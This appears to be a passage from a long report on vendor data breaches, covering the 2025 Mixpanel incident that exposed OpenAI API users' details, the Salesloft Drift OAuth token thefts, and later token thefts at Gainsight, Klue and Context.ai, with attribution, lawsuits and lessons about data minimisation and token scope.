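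These leaks can be quick to fix. After Bekos and colleagues reported their findings, TheLawGPT stopped its leak by changing the tracker's settings. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers responsible before the researchers submitted their paper. But a company has to find the leak first, and a quick check may miss it. In the tests the researchers could run, QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn sent nothing from the conversation when they asked a question, scrolled or clicked elsewhere, and sent chat titles only when they reopened an old chat.

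## The 2025 Mixpanel breach and OpenAI's API customers

In November 2025 an attacker exported customer data from Mixpanel, an analytics vendor. OpenAI had been using Mixpanel's code to track usage of platform.openai.com, where developers create API keys and manage their API accounts, and some of the exported data described people who used the site. The data identified account holders but did not give the attacker access to their accounts.

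### From the text message to the public notice

The attack began with smishing, or phishing by text message. Mixpanel says in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected the campaign on November 8. OpenAI says Mixpanel learned on November 9 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. The dates may not conflict, since Mixpanel could have detected the text messages before it discovered the export.

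Neither company has explained how a text message led to the export. Mixpanel says it afterwards reset every employee's password, replaced compromised credentials for the affected accounts, and searched those accounts' login, session and export records. These steps would make sense if someone had tricked an employee into giving up a login and then used it to download customers' data through the ordinary export feature, but Mixpanel may have taken some of them only as a precaution.

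Mixpanel told OpenAI about the incident shortly after discovering it but didn't share the affected data until November 25, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). OpenAI published its notice the next day. Without the data, OpenAI couldn't tell which users to warn, so the thief had more than two weeks to use those users' details before they heard about the breach.

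Mixpanel published a statement on November 27, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*. The company said the incident had affected "a limited number" of customers and didn't mention that anyone had taken data. In *Mixpanel Security Breach* (2025), an online discussion from the same day, the commenter cobertos complained that Mixpanel had not disclosed which systems the attacker entered, what information was at risk or how many people the breach affected. That is a fair criticism of the public statement, though Mixpanel may have told affected customers more, since it says it contacted all of them directly.

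### What the attacker took

According to OpenAI, the exported data may have included:

- the name on the account
- the email address
- an approximate location (city, state and country), based on the browser
- the operating system and browser
- referring websites, meaning the pages from which someone reached the site
- organisation or user IDs.

OpenAI says the attacker did not get chats, prompts, responses, API requests or API usage records. It says the attacker also did not get passwords, API keys, session or authentication tokens, payment details or government IDs. Keys and tokens particularly needed checking because Mixpanel's code ran on the site where developers create their keys. OpenAI found that no credentials had leaked, so it didn't advise anyone to reset a password or replace a key.

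OpenAI first described the affected people only as API users. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reported that the incident did not affect ChatGPT users, and Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, wrote that Mixpanel hadn't processed the data of people using ChatGPT for everyday tasks. On December 19 OpenAI amended its page to say that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to platform.openai.com.

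OpenAI says it notified these users at the same time as everyone else, so only the public description was wrong. But for more than three weeks, a ChatGPT user who looked up the warning could have found news reports that ChatGPT users were unaffected. They might reasonably have decided that the real warning was a scam.

### A fake email built from the stolen fields

OpenAI warned that attackers could use the data for phishing. Suppose the data included details about Priya Nair, an engineer at Pellam, an invented company whose AI assistant drafts letters.

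| Stolen field | Invented value | Use in a fake email |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Priya Nair | Addresses her as her real account does |
| Email address | priya@pellam.example | Reaches her and reveals her employer |
| Organisation ID | org-4Tq81x | Looks like something only OpenAI would know |
| Location | Leeds, England, UK | Makes a claim about a foreign login more alarming |
| Browser and system | Firefox on Linux | Matches what she sees in real security alerts |
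| Referring website | A coding forum | Suggests what she was working on |

The thief emails Priya that someone abroad has used an API key belonging to org-4Tq81x, and mentions that she normally signs in from Leeds with Firefox on Linux. The thief tells her to replace the key within two hours and links to an imitation of OpenAI's site, with a form for pasting in the current key, supposedly so that it can be cancelled. Priya could easily believe the email because its details about her are correct and replacing a stolen key quickly is good practice.

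A billing version could warn that a payment for org-4Tq81x has failed and that OpenAI will stop answering Pellam's requests at six o'clock. Pellam's product would then stop working for all its customers, so Priya has good reason to hurry. If several people in the stolen data have the same organisation ID, the thief can also identify her colleagues and mention one by name.

Without payment or usage data, the thief can't make the email more convincing by quoting Pellam's last bill or the end of its card number. Priya can protect herself by ignoring the link and opening OpenAI's site as she usually does. OpenAI told users that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat, and recommended multi-factor login. Multi-factor login would help if Priya gave away her password, but not if she gave away an API key, which works without a login.

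Only one company appears to have publicly reported an attempt to misuse the data. Zebraline Group, which sued over the breach, alleged a social-engineering attempt, with no reported loss, and linked it to the incident, according to Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Mixpanel*, which summarises a Bloomberg Law report. The link would be hard to prove unless the message quoted something like an organisation ID, because phishers can find names and work addresses in many other places.

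OpenAI said it had found no evidence of effects on systems or data outside Mixpanel. That is reassuring about OpenAI's own systems, but the company can't see most of the phishing emails its customers receive.

### Other customers and the Pornhub dispute

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using it altogether. This prevented Mixpanel from collecting new data but couldn't recover what the attacker had already copied. OpenAI also announced wider security reviews and stricter requirements for its vendors, but gave no details.

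Mixpanel hasn't published a list of affected customers. All Global News' *Pornhub Hacked* reports that CoinTracker and SwissBorg confirmed they were affected, and Rescana's *Mixpanel Vendor Incident* cites a notice from CoinLedger about an incident at an analytics vendor. All three companies serve people who own cryptocurrency. A list of such people is useful to phishers because victims can rarely reverse a transfer.

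A much more sensitive set of data may or may not have come from the same breach. On December 12, 2025, Pornhub disclosed an incident at an outside analytics provider that affected some of its Premium users, according to SiliconANGLE's *ShinyHunters claims theft of Pornhub Premium user data in extortion attempt* (2025). ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, said it had taken 94GB of data from Mixpanel, containing more than 200 million records. The data allegedly included what people had searched for and watched, according to Paganini's *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity* (2025).

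Pornhub and ShinyHunters both named Mixpanel's breach as the source of the Pornhub data, but Mixpanel denied it. Breached.company's *pornhub faces extortion after shinyhunters steals 200 million premium member records* quotes Mixpanel as saying it had found no sign that anyone had stolen the data from it, in November or at any other time, and that the last access to the data had been legitimate. According to Cyber Daily, Pornhub said the records were at least four years old because it had stopped using Mixpanel in 2021. ShinyHunters claimed to have some from 2023.

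Reuters confirmed some details in a sample of the data with a few former Pornhub users, according to Bright Defense. This is good evidence that at least some of the records were real, but it doesn't show where the hackers got them. Someone could have downloaded the data from Mixpanel years earlier through a customer's account and then lost it elsewhere. If the hackers did take it in the November breach, Mixpanel was still holding viewing histories four years after Pornhub stopped using its service.

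### Two lawsuits without a ruling on care

Jon Woodard, a California resident, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI and Mixpanel on December 1, 2025, five days after OpenAI's notice. He sued on behalf of what he said were thousands of affected users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that he asked for damages and a court order requiring better security. He argued that the companies had broken an implied contract to protect users' information, as well as duties under California law.

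According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, the two defendants responded differently. OpenAI asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration, a private process that its terms of use require. Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, and that their claims would fail anyway because they were customers of OpenAI, not Mixpanel. If both arguments had succeeded, the users could have pursued their claims only against OpenAI, and only in arbitration.

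The plaintiffs dropped the case before answering either argument, so the court ruled on neither. They can file it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reported the dismissal on May 11.

Zebraline's suit got further. Around July 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in Northern California dismissed it at Mixpanel's request because Zebraline hadn't adequately supported its claims, according to Rankiteo. He rejected the claims of breach of confidence and unjust enrichment but allowed Zebraline to rewrite and refile its negligence claim. Neither case has produced a finding on whether Mixpanel's security was adequate or whether OpenAI should have sent it so much data.

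### A second breach in 2026

Attackers breached Mixpanel again on November 26, 2026, exactly a year after OpenAI's notice. They exploited a flaw in third-party open-source software used in Mixpanel's web application. KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach* reports that Mixpanel found the cause on December 1 and disclosed the breach on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *Mixpanel Discloses Second Breach in 13 Months*, adds that the breach affected some customers and that Mixpanel has since fixed the flaw. As of December 5, Mixpanel was still investigating and had not said how many customers were affected or what data the attackers took.

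Mixpanel signed out all users and replaced its internal credentials. According to 商傳媒's *Mixpanel開源元件爆漏洞遭駭 部分客戶帳號外洩急補破網* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, customers' programs can no longer export or query data with a project API secret, a long-lived key that covers a whole project. They must instead use service accounts, separate identities that customers create for particular tasks. Mixpanel also cancelled every outside application's OAuth access, so customers had to approve those connections again. These changes suggest that Mixpanel was worried about stolen keys and tokens as well as copied data, though it hasn't said that the attackers took any keys or tokens.

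### Whether Mixpanel needed the names

Like Pellam in the earlier example, OpenAI could have counted its visitors without telling the vendor who they were. If it had sent Mixpanel random IDs and kept the list matching them to people on its own servers, the 2025 thief would have got users' browsers and cities but not their email addresses. OffSeq's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* recommends generally that companies send analytics vendors only the data they need.

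OpenAI says it used Mixpanel to understand product usage and improve its services, which doesn't explain why it needed names and email addresses. OpenAI may have included them so that support staff could easily look up a customer.

The harm was arguably small, since many developers' names and work addresses are already public and the thief got nothing that gives access to an account. But Jungco quotes a warning from Proton, which sells private email, that "even limited metadata can be dangerous in the wrong hands." So far, the only public evidence of harm is Zebraline's one alleged attempt. Some phishing has probably gone unreported, because people who receive a fake email rarely know where the sender found their details.

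Even so, the criticism of OpenAI seems right. Replacing the names and addresses with random IDs would have taken little effort and removed most of the phishing risk. The harm was limited mainly because OpenAI hadn't sent Mixpanel anything more private. Writesonic was sending Mixpanel chat content six months before the second breach, and Mixpanel has not said whether Writesonic was among the customers affected.

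## The 2025 Salesloft Drift token thefts

Attackers broke into Drift, a sales-chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, and stole the OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' accounts. In August 2025, they used the tokens to download records that Drift's customers kept at Salesforce, and to read some email. The thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations. The tokens gave the attackers access to data held outside Drift, whereas the thief who broke into Mixpanel in November 2025 could take only what Mixpanel had stored.

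### Why a chat tool could read customer records

Drift is a marketing and sales chatbot that connects to customer relationship management (CRM) systems to capture and track possible sales, according to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*. It appears as a chat window on a company's website. A CRM system is a company's database of customers, sales and support cases, and Salesforce is one of the best-known.

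Suppose Pellam, the invented letter-drafting assistant, had Drift on its site. At nine in the evening, a visitor from a lettings agency asks what Pellam costs for 40 people. Pellam's sales team wants Drift to answer, check in Salesforce whether the agency is already a customer, find the salesperson responsible and save the conversation as a new lead. No Pellam employee is logged in then, so Drift has to hold a token that lets it use Salesforce on its own. Drift's customers could also connect it to mailboxes, through a feature called Drift Email, and to many other services.

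None of this requires Pellam's old support cases. But an application connected to Salesforce acts through a user account there and can usually read whatever that account can. If an administrator gives the account wide permissions to save time, Drift's token has them too. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, describes several integrations the firm found that needed very little access but held keys with broad privileges. For example, one integration meant only for reading logs could also edit or delete stored data.

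### From a code repository to customers' tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and posted two summaries of the findings on its *Trust Center*, its page for security notices. The summaries date the first suspicious activity to March 22, 2025, more than four months before anyone used a stolen token.

From March to June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically, such as building a program. They also used Salesloft's personal access tokens, which let software act in a GitHub account, to look around and list the secrets they found. They copied secrets from environment variables as well as code.

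Salesloft hasn't explained what the attackers' workflows did. A workflow can often read the secrets a company stores for its builds, so adding one is a good way to extract them. Mandiant's chart of 2025 campaigns lists Gato-X, a publicly available tool for finding and exploiting weak GitHub workflows, next to its name for these attackers.

The attackers then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft does not say when or how they did this. Mandiant describes a likely method in its general account of attacks on software vendors, in which attackers scan code for credentials, find a long-lived one that opens the vendor's live cloud systems, and discover customers' refresh tokens there.

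CyberScoop criticised Salesloft's September update for not explaining how the attackers entered the GitHub account, how they got from there into the cloud environment, or why Drift kept OAuth tokens in it. Drift's servers needed the tokens in usable form because they had to present them to Salesforce. GitHub could avoid storing usable tokens in 2022 because it issued them, and an issuer needs only enough information to recognise a token when someone presents it. Encryption would have helped Drift if the attackers had reached the stored tokens but not the decryption key, though CircleCI's attacker got both.

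The other two questions are still open. Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of September 30, 2025, adds the personal access tokens to the account of the attack but doesn't say how the attackers obtained them.

### Ten days of queries

The thefts from Salesforce ran from August 8 to at least August 18, according to the Google and Mandiant advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers used Drift's tokens, so Salesforce treated their requests as if they came from Drift, and the attack didn't require a flaw in Salesforce.

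The advisory and Salesloft's notices include some of the queries, which follow a simple order:

1. Count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, to see how much there is.
2. Retrieve details of 20 active users, most recent login first, including names, job titles and phone numbers.
3. Retrieve support cases in bulk. One published query asked for up to 10,000 at a time.
4. Delete the query job, so that an administrator looking at the list of recent jobs wouldn't see it.
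5. Search the downloaded data for passwords and keys.

Deleting the jobs didn't remove Salesforce's logs, which Larsen and colleagues told customers to check. The attackers had clearly automated the work. One of their programs connected to Salesforce under the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

The attackers' network addresses were another clue. Of the 20 addresses that Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Drift's own traffic came from a known set of addresses, and Salesloft later told customers to treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. A customer that had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's known addresses could have refused the attackers' requests.

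On August 9 the attackers also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

### Why support cases contain secrets

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. Sales databases can contain them because companies often keep support cases in the same system, and customers put secrets in support cases when something breaks.

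Say Priya Nair, the invented engineer at Pellam, can't upload files to a storage vendor. She opens a support case and pastes in the command she ran and the error it produced. The command includes Pellam's API key, as every request to the vendor must. A support engineer runs the same command, finds the fault and closes the case. The text stays in the vendor's CRM, and the key keeps working until someone replaces it.

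The ticket is more useful to a thief than the key alone because it also contains the customer's name, Priya's contact details and an explanation of what the key is for. Logs and configuration files cause the same problem, and are harder to check before sending because they may be thousands of lines long.

Searching millions of cases is easy because many keys have a recognisable format. The identifier of a long-term Amazon cloud key begins with AKIA, and people usually paste the secret half of the key nearby. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to search their own data for those letters, for addresses at the data-storage company Snowflake, and for words such as "password" and "secret". They also recommended TruffleHog, a free program that scans text for credentials and that the attackers used too. TruffleHog can contact the service that issued a key to check whether the key still works,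 so a thief doesn't have to try thousands of expired ones.

### What Cloudflare and Elastic found

Cloudflare (2025) gives the most detailed account from a victim. Its services carry traffic for many websites, including Cursor's. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company, and it kept customers' support cases in Salesforce, along with its staff's notes on them.

The first sign of the attackers came on August 9, when they tried to verify a Cloudflare customer's API token, which wasn't valid. They didn't enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account until August 12, so they must have found the token somewhere else. Cloudflare suggests it may have come from another Drift customer. If so, the attackers were testing stolen credentials only a day or so after the earliest known theft.

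On August 12 the attackers listed the types of record that Cloudflare kept. The next day they looked at how it structured its cases and retrieved some. On August 14 they counted accounts, contacts and users, and studied how cases moved between support staff. They also confirmed that they were in the live system rather than a test copy, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. After nearly two days away, they returned on August 16 to count the cases.

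The main theft from Cloudflare took less than four minutes. On August 17 the attackers logged in from a new address at 11:11:23 UTC and started a bulk download at 11:11:56. It ended at 11:15:18, and they deleted the job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare reconstructed this timeline from the remaining logs. The download contained the text, subject lines and contact details from its support cases, but no attachments.

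Salesloft cancelled Drift's Salesforce connections on August 20, but nobody told Cloudflare it was a victim until August 23. Cloudflare's engineers then wrote tools to search the stolen text for Cloudflare credentials and found 104 API tokens. They replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of them. Cloudflare notified the affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the download.

The figure of 104 includes only tokens that Cloudflare had issued. Customers may also have pasted passwords or keys for other companies' services into support cases, and Cloudflare couldn't cancel those. It told customers to treat anything they had shared there as compromised, and they could download their old cases to check. Cloudflare also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, not only Drift, and started replacing the secrets for those connections weekly.

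Elastic, which makes search software, had a much smaller loss. Nobody told it that it was affected, but it used Drift, so it began checking after the public announcements. The attackers didn't access its Salesforce data, but they may have been able to read incoming messages in one email account connected through Drift Email. Elastic scanned the inbox, found a small number of messages with credentials that might still work, and warned the customers who had sent them.

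Elastic's customers had sent credentials by email, as Cloudflare's had in support cases. A company that waited for the vendor to notify it might never have checked the inbox.

### How many companies lost data

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) gave the widely repeated figure. It counts organizations that may have been affected, as did the figure of 18,000 SolarWinds customers. Far fewer companies have publicly described a loss. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 that had confirmed they were affected when Salesloft published its first findings in early September.

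Most SolarWinds customers had a backdoor that nobody used, but in the Drift case Cloudflare, Google and the attackers all described data theft from hundreds of companies or from "numerous" ones. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it lost nothing. Many of the silent companies probably lost business contact details and told only the customers concerned.

The attackers claimed higher figures. ShinyHunters, the extortion group that later claimed to have Pornhub's data, said it had used Drift's tokens to steal more than 1.5 billion Salesforce records from 760 companies. This claim appears in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025), which relays a report by the journalist Lawrence Abrams. The number of companies is plausible. The number of records is a poor measure of how many people were affected, because one customer can have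 an account record, several contacts and dozens of support cases.

Many of the publicly named victims are security companies. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks told customers they were affected. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) also names SpyCloud and PagerDuty, and UpGuard lists BeyondTrust, which Salesforce alerted on August 22. Security companies may be more willing to publish such notices, but their support cases would also be especially useful to a thief.

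| What the attackers took or could read | Whose it was | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and stored secrets | Salesloft | Drift's cloud systems |
| OAuth tokens | Drift's customers | Whatever each token permitted |
| Text of support cases, with contact details | Cloudflare | Customers' Cloudflare accounts, through 104 API tokens |
| Other Salesforce data | BeyondTrust, PagerDuty, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud, Zscaler | Convincing phishing, or further break-ins if the data included credentials |
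| Email in connected mailboxes | Elastic (one mailbox) and a few Google Workspace users | Accounts whose credentials people had sent by email |

A Google Cloud spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that what a company lost depended on how it used Drift and what it kept in connected services. Drift's records alone weren't enough to determine this, so each customer had to search its own systems.

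### The warnings and the shutdown

Salesloft first notified customers on August 20, saying it had "detected a security issue in the Drift application" and asking administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. It said customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection were unaffected. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the notice gave no sign that anyone had already stolen tokens. An administrator could have quickly followed the instructions and seen no reason to investigate.

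Reconnecting straight away may not have been safe. Mandiant's final timeline has the intrusion continuing until September 5, so customers who reconnected immediately gave Drift new tokens while attackers may still have had some access to its systems. However, Salesloft said in its next updates that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity.

On August 28, after confirming that the attackers had stolen email, Google widened the warning and told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers had stolen tokens for hundreds of services, including Slack, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud storage and hosting, and OpenAI. The attackers could have used the OpenAI tokens, but Google's advisory confirmed the use of stolen tokens only against Salesforce and Google Workspace.

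The same day, Salesforce disconnected Drift from its products, including Slack. It then suspended all other Salesloft connections as a precaution, although Mandiant later found no evidence of attacker activity in the main Salesloft application beyond limited reconnaissance. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, which removed the chat window from customers' websites until the service returned on September 16.

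Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services, but it couldn't cancel API keys that customers had created elsewhere and entered into Drift. Customers had to find and cancel those themselves in each service, and any who missed the notice would have left the thief with a working key.

Revoking access also didn't remove a company's data from Salesloft. While its connection to Salesforce was down, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working with the Salesforce data they had already copied.

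### A possible second break-in at Telus Digital

Cloudflare and Google expected the attackers to use the stolen credentials for further attacks. The most serious reported example is the breach of Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company that handles customer service and AI-related work for other businesses. In March 2026, the company confirmed that an intruder had entered some of its systems.

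ShinyHunters said it had found Telus's Google Cloud credentials in the Drift data. According to TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach*, the group said it used them to reach several systems, including a large database in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The group said it downloaded the database, searched it for more credentials and used those to get into further systems, eventually taking almost a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Telus Digital refused to pay the $65 million demanded, according to SC Media's *Telus Digital affirms hack following ShinyHunters assertions*.

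The route and the amount are both the group's claims. Bitdefender's *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft* reports that the company had confirmed the breach, brought in outside investigators and promised to notify affected customers. If the claimed route is right, one overlooked credential allowed the theft of Drift's tokens to lead to a breach of Telus Digital, whose own clients had no reason to think about Drift. It isn't clear how long the credential went unreplaced, since ShinyHunters described a break-in lasting months and may have entered soon after the original thefts.

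### Who stole the tokens

Google calls the attackers UNC6395. "UNC" stands for "uncategorized", a label Google uses to group activity that seems to come from the same people, without identifying them. Cloudflare calls them GRUB1.

Another campaign, earlier in 2025, made attribution harder. Callers posing as IT staff persuaded companies' employees to connect a malicious application to Salesforce. Google labelled them UNC6040, and some victims later received extortion demands in the name of ShinyHunters. Both campaigns used OAuth tokens to take Salesforce data, but UNC6040 got its tokens by tricking each victim into approving a new connection, while UNC6395 stole tokens for connections that victims had approved long before.

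In late August, people on a Telegram channel named after ShinyHunters and two other groups claimed responsibility for the Drift thefts. Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence for this claim, and that what these people knew about the thefts seemed to come from "public reporting alone". The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), published on September 12, treated UNC6040 and UNC6395 as separate groups and linked ShinyHunters' emails only to UNC6040's phone campaign.

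A few days later, ShinyHunters gave the news site BleepingComputer a text file listing source code folders in Salesloft's GitHub repository, according to ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records*. This was stronger evidence than the Telegram posts because outsiders shouldn't have had such a list. But even if the list was genuine, the group could have obtained it from whoever did break in. ITPro also noted that the group's description of the stolen Salesforce data matched Google's analysis, which is weaker evidence because Google had published that analysis three weeks earlier.

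In October, ShinyHunters opened an extortion site and threatened to release Salesforce data from dozens of large companies. This didn't settle the question, because Krebs on Security attributed that data to the phone campaign.

Mandiant still tracked UNC6395 separately in *M-Trends 2026*, but this doesn't rule out a connection with ShinyHunters. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, which the security company Sekoia published with Beazley Security on October 1, 2026, describes ShinyHunters as a name that several distinct groups share. It also found that the group's published figures have repeatedly exceeded what victims confirm. If the name is shared, UNC6395 could be one of the groups using it, or could have passed its data to people who do. The claim about Telus Digital fits either explanation.

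Police have since arrested several people in the wider ShinyHunters investigation. In *FBI warns ShinyHunters members to come forward after alleged leader's arrest*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on September 29 that the FBI had appealed to members to come forward after the arrest of an alleged leader. In *FBI Confirms Multiple Arrests in ShinyHunters Investigation*, Ahmed (2026) described the reported detention of a suspected member in Jordan. In *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest*, Muncaster (2026) described the arrest of a Canadian cybersecurity executive. Because so many people use the ShinyHunters name, an arrest in the investigation doesn't by itself identify who broke into Drift. On the evidence so far, ShinyHunters claimed the thefts and probably had access to some of the stolen material.

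### Whether the AI mattered

Trend Micro's *Domino Effect* presents the case as a breach of an AI app and argues that AI integrations increase companies' risk. The label is accurate, since Drift was an AI chatbot, but the attack didn't depend on the AI. The attackers got into a code repository and a cloud account, then used stolen tokens that would have worked just as well if Drift had no AI features. They didn't trick the chatbot into revealing anything or tamper with its answers.

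The chat agent does help explain why the tokens were there and why they could read so much. A contact form on Pellam's website needs permission only to add a new lead to Salesforce. A chat agent that recognises a returning customer and finds the right salesperson must also be able to read existing records, at any hour and for any visitor. A company that wants a more helpful agent has reason to give it access to more records. The same is true of a chatbot with scripted answers, but companies expect AI agents to handle a wider range of questions.

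That reasoning applies better to customer accounts than to Cloudflare's support cases. A sales agent might need to check whether a visitor is a customer, but would hardly need the full text of every problem the customer has reported. The biggest losses seem to have come from permissions wider than the job required, which a company could have narrowed without giving up the chatbot.

Since the thefts, Salesloft has added Ada Chatbot (in March 2026) and 1Mind (in May 2026) as subprocessors for services including Drift. Both are fourth parties to the companies that use Drift on their websites.

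## Later thefts of access tokens from connected business and AI tools

Any vendor that stores tokens for many customers can lose them as Drift did. By June 2026, ten months after the Drift thefts, attackers had also used stolen tokens belonging to an AI tool called Context.ai and to Gainsight and Klue, two business tools that connect to Salesforce.

### Gainsight and tokens from 2017

Gainsight makes software that uses Salesforce records to help companies manage their existing customers. On November 19, 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's network addresses. The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Salesforce tokens. The oldest dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023, according to *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* by Gainsight's chief technology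 officer.

The attackers had tested about 250 of the tokens in bulk on October 22. From November 16 to 19, they used the ones that still worked to query customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce cancelled all the tokens for Gainsight's apps and removed the apps from its marketplace. Gainsight suspended its connections to other services, including HubSpot and Zendesk, and encouraged customers to replace their Amazon storage keys.

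The number of victims is disputed. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* gives Google's estimate that the attack may have affected more than 200 Salesforce instances (separate customer accounts). Semjonova's *Hackers Stole Data from 200 Companies Following Salesforce-Gainsight Breach* reports this as confirmed theft, but adds that Gainsight first said three organisations were affected and later said "a handful".

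ShinyHunters claimed it broke into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift thefts, and TechRadar reported the connection as fact. One reason to take the claim seriously is that Gainsight was also a victim of the Drift thefts, according to Unit 42 (2025), the research team at Palo Alto Networks. Gainsight said on September 3 that the thieves had probably seen business contacts and the text of some support cases.

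The tokens' age is evidence against the simplest version of this account. Someone who copied Gainsight's current tokens in autumn 2025 would have got many newer ones, and only about 23% of the 285 were still in its systems by late November. Investigators from Mandiant and CrowdStrike also found no sign of an intruder in Gainsight's logs, which went back a year and covered the period of the Drift thefts.

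Gainsight concludes that someone obtained the tokens around August 2023, from its systems or from somewhere outside its control. But the dates only show roughly when the token list was made. If an old copy was still on a laptop or in a forgotten file, someone could have stolen it much later, perhaps with a password from the Drift data. No investigator has confirmed a link to Drift, though the evidence doesn't rule one out.

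Gainsight attributes the damage mainly to its tokens lasting too long. They could keep working until someone cancelled or replaced them. The logs that might have revealed the theft were kept for only a year. Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours.

### Klue and a leftover credential

Klue gathers information about competitors for its customers' sales teams. On June 11, 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to other companies' software. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens, including refresh tokens for Salesforce, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). As at CircleCI, encryption would probably not have protected the tokens, because the attacker's code ran inside the service that decrypted them.

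CrowdStrike couldn't determine how the attacker got the GitHub token. Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, wrote that the attack seemed to start with a credential that hadn't been used in a long time but still worked. Klue had created it to try out an integration that it later abandoned.

The attacker started querying customers' Salesforce records on June 11, according to Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026). Salesforce warned Klue on June 12, and the same morning Klue disabled the affected servers and the GitHub token and replaced its OAuth credentials. Salesforce disabled Klue's app on June 17, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

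Klue switched off connections to nine services, including HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Google Drive and Slack. Some customers told Klue that the attacker had taken data from Salesforce and Gong, which records sales calls. Gong said in *Klue Security Incident* (2026) that it had found no direct impact on customers' call recordings or transcripts.

Many of the known victims were again security companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens* reports that Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium confirmed unauthorised access to their Salesforce accounts. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* confirms that someone copied the company's sales data too. A later list named nearly 200 companies, but Huntress called the claims unverified.

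Klue alerted its customers on June 13 but did not say which of them the attacker had reached. Three days later, Huntress employees received emails giving them 48 hours to reply. Huntress got query logs from Salesforce and Gong to determine what data the attacker had accessed. The attacker had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from Salesforce, and had seen only information about Huntress's own employees in Gong. Huntress found no theft of passwords or of data from its security products.

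The extortion group, which calls itself Icarus, later told Klue it was deleting the stolen data. It also warned that a second group might have taken some of the data from Icarus and was threatening Klue's customers, according to Cyber Daily's *Klue hackers begin deleting data, but new threat actor risks derailing negotiations* (2026). If the warning was true, Icarus couldn't have deleted every copy. The second group alleged that Klue had paid Icarus, but TechCrunch couldn't verify this.

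### Vercel and an employee's AI tool

Vercel hosts websites and apps for other companies and stores the environment variables their programs need. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had reached some of those variables after compromising Context.ai. The statements from Vercel (2026) and from Context.ai, in its *Security Update* (2026), describe this sequence:

1. At least one Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite with a work Google account and chose "Allow All" permissions. The suite's AI agents could act in users' other applications.
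2. An intruder entered Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai discovered this in March 2026, and now thinks the intruder probably took some users' OAuth tokens.
3. The attacker used the access gained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
4. From there the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account, and then into Vercel's internal systems.
5. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive".

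The two accounts agree on the connection between the companies, but they aren't fully independent. Context.ai learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from information Vercel gave it. Neither company explains how access to a Google account led to access to a Vercel account. Trend Micro (2026) traces the break-in at Context.ai to password-stealing malware in about February, which neither company mentions.

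When Context.ai found the intruder in March, it hired CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the affected servers, but the shutdown didn't cancel the tokens already stolen from those servers.

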